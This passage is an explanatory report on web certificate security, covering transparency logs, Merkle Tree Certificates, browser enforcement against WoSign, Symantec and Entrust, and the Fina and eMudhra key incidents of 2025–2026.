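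Witnesses would be a more general solution. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last tree head it saw from a log, requests a consistency proof for the next one, and signs the new head only if the proof is valid. An honest witness would not sign both versions of a split tree. If browsers required signatures from several witnesses, a dishonest operator would have to corrupt enough of them to get both versions signed. Witness software exists, according to transparency.dev, but Chrome's current certificate rules are based on the number of SCTs and don't require witness signatures.

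### A logged certificate can still be false

A log shows that a certificate exists and which authority signed it, but not whether the bank asked for it or whether the authority checked who controlled the domain. Logs accept false certificates as readily as genuine ones, provided they lead back to an accepted root.

CT therefore exposes bad certificates but doesn't prevent them. The false certificate works in browsers as soon as it has its SCTs, but may not be visible in the log until the merge delay has passed. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues put the longest invisible period at twice the merge delay, because a log may also serve a tree head that is one merge delay old. An attacker who needs only an hour to collect passwords may be finished before the bank reads its alert. Even then, the authority might refuse to revoke the certificate.

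Someone also has to monitor the log. transparency.dev compares an unread log to shop security footage that nobody watches, which is useful only for reconstructing a theft afterwards. Large companies can be careless about monitoring too. In 2025, Cloudflare's alerts missed unauthorised certificates for its own 1.1.1.1 service.

People who check the log must also be able to recognise a false entry, and whether they can depends on what the log records. If a certificate names a bank, only the bank knows for certain whether it ordered the certificate. Other logs are easier for strangers to check because each entry refers to something they can look up or reproduce. The programming language Go has a log that records a hash for each version of a software package, and anyone can confirm that no version has two different hashes. The makers of a small computer called USB Armory log the source code,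 the build tools and the hash of the finished program, so anyone can build the program again and see whether the hash matches.

An outsider can see how long a certificate is valid, which kind of key it uses and whether it follows the formatting rules, but not whether the bank ordered it. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, credits CT with finding problems at many authorities, including problems the authorities hadn't noticed.

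Outsiders can also measure a whole industry without asking it for data. In December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys of a common type called P-256 from 15 March 2027. Within a day, Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, had used the logs to estimate that about 23% of unexpired certificates depended on such a key, close to Google's own figure of about 25%. Hurst also showed that three authorities accounted for nearly all of these certificates.

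### What publication costs in privacy

Publishing every certificate means publishing every domain name in it. A company that gets a certificate for a test site, a remote-access server or an unannounced product puts that name in a permanent public record. Laurie and colleagues warn in "Certificate Transparency Version 2.0" that attackers can use the logs to discover names that would otherwise be hard to find. Some names also reveal which software a server runs, which helps an attacker choose how to attack it.

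The public record is useful to the bank because it contains the bank's name. While developing CT, engineers proposed ways to hide parts of such names, but Chrome supports none of them. Chromium explains that a dishonest authority or an attacker could use the same feature to hide a false certificate from the domain's owner.

Site owners can keep some names out of the log. A wildcard certificate covers all the names directly under a domain, so the log shows the domain but not the individual names. An organisation can also run a private authority for its internal machines, but it must then install that authority's root certificate on every device. Most sites lose little by having their names published, since they want visitors to find them, but a log of what AI agents do for their customers would reveal far more.

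### Logs made of tiles

The logs have changed since 2013, mostly in ways that version 2.0 of the specification did not propose. Version 2.0 formally replaced the 2013 specification, but Google's policy for logs in Chrome still refers to the 2013 protocol and to a newer design based on tiles.

The original type of log runs a database and computes an answer to each request for a proof or a batch of entries. This takes a lot of resources as the log grows. A tile-based log cuts its tree into fixed blocks of hashes, called tiles, and publishes them as ordinary files. A full tile never changes, so web servers can store copies and serve them with little computation. Anyone who wants a proof downloads the relevant tiles and picks out the hashes. The mathematics is the same as in the example of eight certificates.

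In August 2026, another party began copying large numbers of certificates into the Tuscolo2026h2 log, which runs tile-based software called Sunlight. Submissions rose from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. The log's operators reported that it rejected most submissions for half an hour (Valsorda, 2026, *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*). People could still read the log, and every certificate it had accepted entered the tree within its merge delay of 60 seconds.

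An authority whose submission fails can submit to another log, so this kind of fault is much less serious than a broken promise. Anyone with an SCT from that night can also check part of the operators' account by requesting an inclusion proof to see whether the log contains the certificate.

### Certificates built from the tree

A larger change is due in 2027. Browser makers want signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, and these are much larger than current ones. An ML-DSA-44 signature, one of the new standard types, takes 2,420 bytes, while a P-256 signature takes about 70. A typical certificate arrives with at least four signatures, including the authority's, one on the intermediate certificate, and two in SCTs. With ML-DSA-44, four signatures alone would take nearly 10,000 bytes for each new browser connection.

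The logs also need a new kind of signature. The 2013 specification allows them to sign only with P-256 or RSA keys, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. Someone who could forge the logs' signatures could attach SCTs to a false certificate that no log had received.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of signatures by making the log part of the certificate. It is a draft standard by engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and the software company Geomys. Authorities currently sign each certificate separately and then send it to logs run by others. In the new design, an authority puts each site's name and key into a tree and signs the tree.

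If the eight certificates in the earlier example were one batch, the authority would sign the root once. The third site's certificate would contain the site's name and key, plus h4, h12 and h5678. The browser would repeat the four steps and compare the result with a root it trusts. Real batches could contain millions of certificates, but the proof would still be under a thousand bytes.

The browser also needs a trustworthy copy of the root. A site can send a larger certificate that includes the signatures on the tree, or the browser can receive selected roots, which the designers call landmarks, in advance. *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* (Benjamin, 2025) explains that a site can then send a smaller certificate to any browser that already has the right landmark. A site would keep both certificates. The larger one is ready at once, and the smaller one typically takes a couple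 of hours, according to *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026).

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) presents transparency as built into this system, because an authority can't issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. The mathematics guarantees that any working certificate is in a tree, since it needs an inclusion proof to work, but not that the tree is public. An authority that runs its own log could sign one tree for its victims and another for everyone else, just as a log operator could.

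The design addresses this with cosigners, which resemble the witnesses that CT lacks. An earlier draft, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), defines a cosignature as a signature by the authority or another party over all or part of the tree. Google's plan includes cosigners that keep their own copies of an authority's log. If browsers require signatures from cosigners independent of the authority, the authority will find it much harder to hide a certificate. The protection will therefore depend on how many cosigners browsers require and who runs them.

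Google began testing the new certificates with Cloudflare on real traffic, backing each one with an ordinary certificate in case of failure. In February 2026, it planned to invite experienced log operators to issue the first public certificates in the first quarter of 2027, and to admit other authorities from the third quarter. By 3 December, Google was working with authorities to make the certificates available "very early next year", and most other major browser makers had announced support.

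The new certificates will also expire sooner. Ristić expects a limit of seven days, compared with up to 200 under current rules. Apple has already announced the seven-day limit for its own plans. A false certificate that nobody managed to revoke would then stop working within a week. Site owners, however, would have less time to fix a failed renewal. Someone who renews after four days would have three days to fix it before the site goes down.

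Google is also exploring a public record of the evidence that an authority relied on when it decided that an applicant controlled a domain. Logs don't currently let anyone test that decision. With the record, anyone could repeat the check, and a stranger might recognise a false certificate without asking the domain's owner.

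## How do browsers make certificate authorities answer for failures?

A log can show that an authority signed a bad certificate, but it can't stop the authority from signing another. Browser makers can, because websites have little use for a certificate that Chrome or Safari rejects. They used this power in an emergency against DigiNotar in 2011. Since then they have set up a regular process for using it, with written rules, yearly audits and public reports of every breach, and have removed authorities without any evidence of an attack.

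### Who sets the rules

Certificate authorities and browser makers jointly agree on a common set of rules, the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements. These cover, among other things, how an authority checks that an applicant controls a domain, what a certificate may contain and how fast the authority must revoke a faulty one. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), no single organisation, including Google, may grant an exception to them.

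Each root program, not the Forum, decides which authorities to accept, and its policy can be stricter than the Forum's rules. Google judges whether a root certificate brings Chrome's users more value than risk. It requires 30 days' notice before the sale of an authority, and the buyer may not assume that it inherits Chrome's trust. From March 2027, Google will phase out authorities that offer no automatic way to issue and renew certificates.

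An auditor must examine each authority at least once a year, with no gap between the periods covered. The authority can use WebTrust, a set of criteria from the accounting profession, or the criteria of ETSI, a European standards body. Chrome accepts the ETSI criteria at its discretion. Google can also order an extra audit, for example to confirm that an authority has fixed a fault.

Authorities still hire and pay their auditors, as DigiNotar did, but outsiders now learn more from the audits. The root programs share a database of authorities, the Common CA Database (CCADB). CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026) require an authority to publish a report on any fault an auditor finds. The programs also ask auditors to state whether the authority's public reports describe its failures accurately.

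### Incident reports

Any breach of the Forum's rules, a root program's rules or the authority's own published policy counts as an incident. The authority must report it in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, even if it seems harmless. Anyone else with good evidence can open a report, and the authority must respond.

The deadlines are short. Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* lists the deadlines for revocation, and Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure* gives the one for serious vulnerabilities. The rest come from CCADB.

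| Time allowed | What the authority must do |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Notify Mozilla of a serious vulnerability or security incident |
| 24 hours or 5 days, depending on the fault | Revoke the faulty certificates |
| 72 hours | Publish a first report, or answer an outsider's, with the known damage and whether the problem continues |
| 14 days after the first disclosure | Publish the full report |
| 7 days | Respond to each public question |

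In its full report, the authority must state how many certificates the fault affected and identify those that are still valid. Where possible, it should also give outsiders a way to find all of them independently. The timeline must begin before the discovery, with the changes that led to the fault. The authority must also list similar incidents from the past two years, including other authorities', and explain each cause and why nobody noticed it earlier. One section covers where the authority "got lucky". Every fault needs a remedy with a due date and a measure of success, preferably one that the public can check. An authority that misses a revocation deadline must report the delay separately.

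Even a late report counts as a failure. In January 2026 the Chinese authority CFCA reported itself for publishing a full report 14 days late. It had misunderstood the guidelines, according to songxinlei in *CFCA*.

Much of an incident report is the authority's account of itself. But the certificates are in public logs, so readers can search the logs for other certificates with the same fault and compare the results with the authority's list.

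Public reporting may also discourage candour. In *Request for Input*, a Let's Encrypt engineer describes writing these reports as "nerve-wracking", even at a company that avoids blaming its staff, because too many incidents might lead to removal. CCADB tries to reassure authorities that the quality of their reports matters more than the number.

### WoSign and StartCom

Mozilla and Apple distrusted two certificate authorities, WoSign in China and StartCom in Israel, in 2016. Mozilla had found that WoSign backdated certificates to get around a ban on SHA-1, an outdated hash function, and that it had bought StartCom without telling browser makers. Their majority owner, Qihoo 360, offered to separate the two companies and replace WoSign's chief executive, but Mozilla still distrusted both. Firefox and Chrome refused certificates that either company issued after 21 October 2016, and Chrome dropped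 the older ones in stages during 2017.

StartCom appealed to small sites because it was cheap. The following year, one of its customers complained in a public Google Chrome discussion that other authorities charged more than ten times as much. The customer attributed the whole affair to one bad certificate and StartCom's lie about its relationship with WoSign. But a lie about who controls an authority is serious, because a root program has to know whose promises it is accepting.

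### Symantec

Symantec was far larger. Its brands included VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, and in January 2015 it accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates. Its share of certificate checks in Firefox's usage data was 42%, though Google cautioned that busy sites inflated this figure.

In September 2015, Google caught Symantec issuing certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec blamed three employees, according to Slashdot's *Google Reducing Trust In Symantec Certificates Following Numerous Slip-Ups*. On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's mailing list pointed to more questionable certificates. The count started at 127 and grew with each round of questions from Google's engineers, reaching at least 30,000 certificates issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision.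 It had also known for some time about security weaknesses at these organisations, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec insisted only the 127 certificates were suspicious. Google complained that Symantec had failed to ensure proper checks before issuing the 30,000 certificates and had disclosed the problems only when asked. Google did not allege that anyone had used any of them in an attack.

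Google decided against removing Symantec all at once. Site owners would have had no time to choose another authority, and visitors would have seen so many warnings that they learned to ignore them. Some sites also needed Symantec's old roots to reach older devices.

In March 2017 Google instead proposed that Chrome gradually reduce the maximum validity period it accepted for Symantec certificates, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. Chrome would also stop giving special recognition to Symantec's Extended Validation (EV) certificates for at least a year. Before issuing an EV certificate, an authority checks the organisation's identity as well as its control of the domain.

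Web developers replied that they couldn't work out when their own sites would break. One suggested a series of increasingly severe warnings. Google had considered and rejected this because the browser would have kept sending private data, such as login cookies, over connections it no longer trusted.

The final plan, settled in July after months of debate, set fixed dates. Gerv (2017) explained on Mozilla's mailing list that Mozilla could have acted sooner, but would then have taken the lead in breaking sites. Symantec chose a rival, DigiCert, to run new issuing systems from 1 December 2017. According to Terms.Law, Symantec also announced that it would sell DigiCert the whole business for $950 million and a 30% stake in DigiCert.

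Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* sets out how Chrome carried out the plan:

- Chrome 65 refused certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017.
- Chrome 66, released in April 2018, refused those issued before June 2016, which Chromium considered the riskiest.
- Chrome 70, released in October 2018, refused all the rest, first for a small share of users and within several weeks for everyone.

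Symantec's removal took about 19 months from Google's first proposal. Comodo's size had protected it from removal in 2011. Removal in stages made size a weaker protection, but it left users relying on Symantec's doubtful certificates during those months.

### Entrust

Chrome removed Entrust from its root store for a pattern of poor compliance. Entrust was a small authority with large customers, including many banks. In June 2024, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 571,469 valid Entrust certificates, less than 0.1% of those Chrome accepted, which made Entrust the 20th-largest authority (*How the removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store*).

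In March 2024, a Google engineer reported that more than 20,000 of Entrust's EV certificates lacked a required link to the authority's published policy. Entrust thought the rule was a mistake. It kept issuing certificates without the link and declined to revoke the existing ones, arguing that they harmed nobody and that thousands of customers would have to replace theirs, many by hand. On 18 March, within hours of an objection from Chrome's root program, Entrust corrected the certificates and agreed to revoke the faulty ones. Three weeks later, it had revoked only about half of them.

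After similar incidents in 2020, Entrust had promised Mozilla that it would not again choose to leave misissued certificates unrevoked, and that it would plan to meet the revocation deadlines of 24 hours or five days. In May 2024, Mozilla published a list of Entrust's failures since then. It called the original faults relatively minor but said that Entrust's response had made them much worse. Mozilla asked Entrust to submit a report with measurable commitments by 7 June.

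Engineers reviewed Entrust's report in public. Mike Shaver, a participant in Mozilla's discussion, pointed out that it listed the creation of a "change control board" as complete. The report did not explain what the board would decide or how anyone could tell whether it worked.

Shaver also objected to an email that Entrust had posted to show that it had warned customers. Entrust had blacked out a passage telling customers to choose "Revoke within 30 days", although the limit was five days. Entrust replied that the 30-day choice was a standard option in its software and that it had not tried to conceal anything. The public could judge the dispute only because somebody outside the company had the full email.

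Google announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would refuse Entrust certificates issued after 11 November. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken commitments and a lack of measurable progress. It does not cite any attack or stolen key. Mozilla followed on 31 July with a cut-off of 30 November. Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new promises were not meaningfully different from the ones it had broken. Apple also distrusted Entrust, including its certificates for email and timestamping, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust.

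Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), wrote in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that the company had misread the rules, allowed delays to give its customers flexibility, and made further errors unrelated to security. Wilkinson added that Entrust had since moved its compliance staff into a larger department and set up new review boards.

Nobody showed that Entrust's errors had harmed a visitor, so this defence has some merit. But browser makers also needed to know how Entrust would behave if a certificate were dangerous. Entrust wrote in Bugzilla that it could revoke on time if necessary. The only evidence was its conduct since 2020, which suggested that it could not.

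Entrust stayed in business and began vetting applicants for another authority, SSL.com, which checks that applicants control their domains, signs the certificates and is responsible for any failures. In January 2025, participants on Mozilla's list discussed *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025), about a sale to a third authority.

### Refusing new certificates while keeping old ones

Google could act against Entrust in under five months because Chrome could by then distrust an authority's certificates based on their date. Chrome checks the earliest timestamp in a certificate's SCTs. If it is later than the cut-off, visitors see a full-page warning; otherwise, the certificate works until it expires. For example, a bank with a 398-day Entrust certificate issued on 1 October 2024 could have used it in Chrome until November 2025 and changed authority when it had to renew anyway.

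Each certificate also has a start date, but the authority writes that date and can falsify it, as WoSign did. A log signs the SCT, so an authority would need the log's help to backdate it.

Firefox decided which Entrust certificates to trust by the date written in the certificate itself. Ayer, who founded the certificate company SSLMate, argues in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that this gave almost no protection against a dishonest authority. Firefox did not yet require certificates to be in public logs, so a backdated one would probably have gone unnoticed. Ayer sees Firefox's method as a way to retire an authority that has fallen short but isn't immediately dangerous. An authority whose keys are exposed needs a faster response, such as Chrome's immediate block on eMudhra's weak keys in October 2026.

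The cut-off dates were also missing from many Linux and open-source programs, which use copies of Mozilla's root store in a format with no standard place for such dates. Ayer found that most of these programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones. Operators of mail servers and similar services therefore had reason to replace certificates that browsers would still accept.

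### Why expiry works where revocation failed

Distrust by date takes full effect only when the last certificate issued before the cutoff expires. Because certificates lasted at most 398 days, Mozilla could remove Entrust's roots entirely from 2 January 2026 without breaking any site. Shorter certificate lifetimes shorten this wait.

The CA/Browser Forum has cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 60 months in 2012 to 200 days in 2026, and will lower it to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. From 2029, an authority will also have to recheck who controls a domain before issuing a certificate if its last check is more than 10 days old.

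The failures of 2011 showed that an authority may overlook a bad certificate and that word of a revocation may not reach the browser. Entrust later showed that an authority may also delay revocation. But to enforce expiry, the browser needs only the date in the certificate and a working clock, and an attacker can't change the date without invalidating the authority's signature.

Expiry is slow, though. Under a 47-day limit, the false Google certificate that DigiNotar's intruder made on 10 July 2011 would have expired around 26 August, after about three weeks of interception in Iran and only three days before DigiNotar revoked it. An intruder who still controlled the signing servers could also have made another. The limit helps most with certificates that nobody finds or that an authority is reluctant to revoke. A five-year certificate that escaped notice in 2011 could have worked until 2016.

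A 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes makes more work for site owners, who will have to renew about eight times a year, which is hardly practical by hand. Google's requirement for automatic renewal is meant to help, and it also weakens the argument that customers need weeks to replace a certificate. Entrust promised in 2020 to recommend automation to its customers, but participants in Mozilla's discussion complained that the company charged extra for it.

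### The power of a few browser makers

Censys notes that a certificate authority needs approval from at least Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft to do business on the public web. Google decides at its "sole discretion" which authorities Chrome trusts. It also runs its own authority, Google Trust Services, so it judges its competitors. Several participants in the Entrust dispute noticed that Entrust gave way when Google's staff objected, but not when Mozilla's did.

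These decisions also burden people who did nothing wrong. The former StartCom customer accused Google of hurting tens of thousands of innocent site owners to punish Symantec over procedure. Some of Symantec's customers had to replace their certificates twice. Browser makers can also burden authorities that have broken no rule. Under Google's plan to reject P-256 authority keys from 15 March 2027, affected sites have a little over three months to get new certificates, or their visitors will see full-page warnings (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*).

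One participant in Mozilla's discussion wanted to leave Entrust's punishment to the market. Shaver answered that an authority's first responsibility is to the web's users, not its customers. Another participant doubted that an authority's shareholders or the law would agree. Shaver's view fits how the market works, because site owners choose the authority but visitors bear most of the risk. Customers who liked Entrust's flexibility about deadlines had little reason to leave. A browser maker acts for visitors and can refuse the authority's certificates.

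Browser makers also do much of this work in public, and authorities can influence the rules. Nineteen authorities sent 98 comments on a draft of Chrome's policy in late 2024, and Google changed the text and consulted them again, according to Google Chrome's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025). Google had earlier proposed removing roots after seven years but settled on 15 after hearing from authorities, according to Google Chrome's *Moving Forward, Together*.

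Other browser makers have been less open. In 2017 Google wrote that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced changes in their trust of certificate authorities beforehand. Google made its decision on Entrust while Mozilla was still reviewing Entrust's report in public, so the discussion informed Google's decision without binding it.

The public process therefore safeguards the evidence better than it safeguards the verdict. Anyone could look up Entrust's faulty certificates and read the promises it had broken, but no rule set how many failures were too many. This leaves browser makers with discretion, which European lawmakers have tried to limit. It would be more worrying if browser makers had used it against authorities with clean records, but WoSign, Symantec and Entrust had all broken rules, and site owners had time to switch to another authority. Companies that disagree with Google can also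 set Chrome on their own computers to keep trusting a root that Google has rejected.

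## How well has the new system worked?

Two failures that came to light after Entrust's removal show how well the public logs and root programs work. In September 2025, outsiders reported that an authority called Fina had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for a service run by Cloudflare. In October 2026, a researcher showed that the private keys of eight intermediates at the Indian authority eMudhra were numbers below 256. Anyone could have found either fault from public data more than a year earlier. Once someone reported them, the companies that had to act did so within days, sometimes within hours.

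| | Fina | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the fault | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Report that led to action | September 2025 | October 2026 |
| Who found it | Outsiders reading the logs | A researcher testing the keys |
| Who had missed it | Cloudflare, despite its own alerts | eMudhra, another authority and two audits |
| Who was safe anyway | Users of Chrome, Firefox and Safari | Users of browsers that require logging |
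| Who was exposed | Users of Windows and Edge | Users of software that ignores the logs |

### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the network address 1.1.1.1 that translates site names into network addresses. Many devices reach it over an encrypted connection and check its certificate much as a browser checks a website's. Fina, a Croatian authority, issued the twelve certificates for this address between February 2024 and August 2025, according to Particle.news' *Fina CA Mis-Issued 12 TLS Certificates for Cloudflare’s 1.1.1.1, Now Revoked* (2025). An attacker who had one of them with its private key, and could redirect a user's traffic, could have posed as the service, recorded which sites the user looked up, and sent back false addresses.

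Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts that the unauthorized certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders who wrote to its vulnerability disclosure program and to a mailing list about Certificate Transparency (CT). *TLS Certificate Slip-Up on 1.1.1.1*, a post by the certificate seller Certera, adds that Cloudflare admitted failing to monitor its own transparency alerts.

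An outsider could have recognised these entries as suspicious. Anyone can look up who holds a network address, and CyberInsider reports that the entries named 1.1.1.1 alongside domains such as test1.hr. That made them easier to spot than a false certificate for a bank, but they still went unreported for about a year and a half.

Root store decisions protected more people than monitoring did. Google, Mozilla and Apple had never accepted Fina, so Chrome, Firefox and Safari would have rejected its certificates from the start. Microsoft had accepted Fina, which left Edge and other Windows software exposed. After Cloudflare raised the alarm, Fina revoked the certificates on 4 September 2025 and Microsoft began to block them.

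Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates for testing, kept the private keys under its control and destroyed them. Cloudflare found no signs of impersonation but could not verify what had happened to the keys. The logs let outsiders count and date the certificates, which DigiNotar could not reliably do for its own. There may have been more than twelve, because some Windows software would have accepted a Fina certificate that had not been logged.

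### Eight private keys below 256

eMudhra was one of very few Indian authorities that the main browsers accepted, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. On 30 April 2025 it created keys for eight new intermediates. Six were for signing website certificates and two for code-signing certificates, which tell an operating system who published a program. In May another authority, Sectigo, signed certificates for the same eight keys, so software could accept them through either company's root.

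The keys are of a type called P-384. Everyone who uses this type starts from the same published point, G, on a particular curve. The private key is a whole number, d, and the public key is the point that results from adding d copies of G together:

public key = d × G

The curve has its own rules for addition, which always produce another point on the curve. Computing the public key is quick even for an enormous d, because a computer can double G repeatedly to get 2 × G, 4 × G, 8 × G and so on. If d is a random number of up to 384 bits, nobody knows a practical way to work back to it from the public key, and there are about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities, far too many to try.

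eMudhra's eight private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Each fits in a single byte. An attacker can therefore compute 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, and compare each result with the public key in the certificate. For the weakest key the fourth attempt matches, and no key of this size takes more than 255 attempts. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, describes recovering all eight on a laptop in under a second. An AI agent later did the same from a single prompt, Helme told Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*.

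DigiNotar's intruder had to break in to gain the power to sign for any website, and the break-in left traces and could be roughly dated. Anyone with a copy of one of the eMudhra certificates could have worked out its private key without breaking in or leaving a trace.

An ordinary inspection of the certificates would not have exposed the fault because, as Helme points out, 4 × G is a valid point on the curve and the certificates pass every structural check. Finding the fault required trying small numbers as private keys. eMudhra, its auditors, Sectigo or any browser maker could have done this in 2025 with almost no effort, if they had thought of it.

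Even this test can find faults but can't rule them out. A private key that isn't found in 255 guesses could still be the number 300, or come from a predictable formula. A public key alone can't show that its owner chose the private key at random.

### What went wrong at the key ceremony

Certificate authorities create their most important keys at a key ceremony, a formal session in which staff follow a written script. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes eMudhra's preliminary account of its ceremony from Mozilla's public bug tracker. eMudhra planned to export the new keys to data centres in the United States and Europe because some customers had requirements about where their data was kept, so it added a rehearsal to its usual script. In the rehearsal, the secure hardware that held the keys would encrypt each private key for transport, decrypt it and load it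 back in.

According to eMudhra, the original keys were sound. But after the rehearsal, the hardware held two key objects with the same label for each intermediate, and staff did not realise they contained different data. The reloaded keys were weak, and eMudhra used them by mistake when it prepared the certificates. It also sent the weak public keys to Sectigo.

This explains how the wrong keys got into the certificates, but not how a rehearsal of encryption and decryption produced a key of 4. eMudhra blamed a flaw in the script and was still examining it when it gave this account. Hochstein notes the irony that a customer's security requirement and a test both contributed to the failure.

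eMudhra may have had a warning within weeks. On 29 May 2025 it published revocation lists for six new intermediates with signatures from the wrong keys, according to its incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla. An outsider noticed. eMudhra blamed a manual process that had pointed to the wrong key configuration, and it replaced the lists.

Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the weak-key case, links to that earlier report. The link doesn't prove that the six intermediates in that report were the six website intermediates with weak keys. If they were, two keys with the same label could explain the wrong signatures. Asking why a second key existed might then have exposed the fault more than a year earlier.

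The reporting system did catch smaller lapses. In *eMudhra*, company representative naveen.ml reported that eMudhra had created an intermediate certificate on 30 April 2025 and disclosed it two days after the deadline. According to a further report on Mozilla Bugzilla, Google's review of an eMudhra application in November 2025 found that the company had also been late to disclose other intermediates, created in July 2024. One of eMudhra's private keys was the number 4 while reviewers were checking the dates of its filings.

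### What the auditors checked

eMudhra told the public that the fault had survived two independent audits in 18 months. Greig, who reports this, does not name the auditors, and the firm that examined the April 2025 ceremony, if any did, has not been publicly identified in the main accounts of the case.

An attestation for an earlier ceremony shows what this kind of audit covers. Digital Age Strategies (2024), in its *Independent Assurance Report*, examined how eMudhra created ten root keys, none of them the weak keys, on 8 February 2024. The auditor reviewed the script against industry practice, tested the controls that protected the keys, and watched the ceremony to check that staff followed the script. The report lists no test of the finished keys. The auditor concluded that management's statement about the ceremony was fair "in all material respects".

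A ceremony can pass this kind of audit when staff faithfully follow a faulty script, and eMudhra says its script was faulty. Auditors are supposed to review the script, so a careful one might have found the flaw. But trying small numbers against the finished certificates would have revealed it without any knowledge of the script. KPMG's 2011 audit of TURKTRUST had a similar limit.

eMudhra has since hired KPMG as an external reviewer, as webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reported on 30 October. No findings from KPMG were public by early December. eMudhra has also promised the root programs a full report on the cause.

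### From report to removal

The researcher who reported the weak keys, known as Wayne, gave the root programs proof they could check themselves. Wayne used each of the eight private keys to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". Anyone can verify the signatures by downloading them, with the message and certificates, from *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public website about the case. Only someone with the private keys could have made those signatures, so browser makers didn't have to trust Wayne or wait for eMudhra to confirm the problem.

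Google received the report at 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October 2026, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), and blocked the keys in Chrome that evening. Mozilla received it at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's message to Mozilla's mailing list, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. eMudhra's chairman said the company revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery.

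Chrome and Firefox applied the blocks without an update or a restart. The blocks of 2011 had reached only people who installed an update. Google blocked the keys rather than individual certificates, so its block also covered the certificates from Sectigo.

eMudhra's two roots then met different fates. Mozilla and Google decided to remove the one that had signed the weak intermediates. On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website-certificate business voluntarily. Its chairman said that the business brought in 1% of revenue, and complained of rising compliance costs and attention on social media. The company's shares had fallen 40% in two days.

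Google was still considering the other root, whose keys nobody had shown to be weak. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would refuse certificates under this root whose earliest log timestamp was later than 16 November 2026. Older certificates would keep working. Google explained that eMudhra's answers about its handling of keys had not convinced it that the danger was limited to the eight known keys.

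That would have been hard for any authority to show. Google could test the eight weak keys itself, but not whether eMudhra had generated its other keys properly. It had to judge the company's records and explanations, so this part of the decision still depended on eMudhra's reputation.

iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more of eMudhra's certificate authorities had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust. People complained to Mozilla that two Indian government sites, tec.gov.in and udyamregistration.gov.in, would not load, and Mozilla filed both complaints as duplicates of the eMudhra case. That case was still open on 10 November.

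### What the missing log entries proved

After the DigiNotar break-in, investigators could not rule out more false certificates. The public logs gave much better evidence in the eMudhra case, at least for browsers.

Because Chrome requires SCTs, an attacker would have had to submit any forged certificate to the logs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* reports that the logs contained no entries for certificates from these intermediates. Unless log operators broke their promises to publish, nobody had a forged certificate that Chrome would accept.

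According to the website, the same conclusion holds for Edge, Safari and Firefox, which began requiring logging after the Entrust affair. It doesn't extend to old versions that lack the requirement. For up-to-date browsers, it covers the whole period since April 2025, including the roughly 17 months when nobody was looking for an attack.

The absence of log entries is much stronger evidence than most assurances that nobody has exploited a flaw, because an attack on these browsers could not have worked without creating an entry. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, had seen no malicious use of the keys by 21 October, according to Otto, and eMudhra said that there had been no data breach. But an attacker who had used the keys quietly might have left nothing for either to find.

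The logs also support eMudhra's statement that none of the eight intermediates had issued certificates to customers, at least for websites. They can't be used to check the two code-signing keys, because browsers' logging rules apply only to website certificates. CERT-In warned that an attacker could use forged code-signing certificates to make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted publisher.

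### Software that does not check the logs

Besides browsers, programs such as curl, which downloads files, and programming languages such as Python, Go and Java also check certificates when they connect to websites. Helme explains that, by default, most of this software accepts a certificate from any authority on a list stored with it, without checking whether the certificate has been revoked or logged. AI agents often use this kind of software to install packages or call online services.

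eMudhra's and Sectigo's revocations had no effect on these programs. It is also impossible to know whether anyone attacked the programs, because an attacker could have forged a certificate, kept it out of the logs and intercepted a connection, and the missing entries would look the same as they do now.

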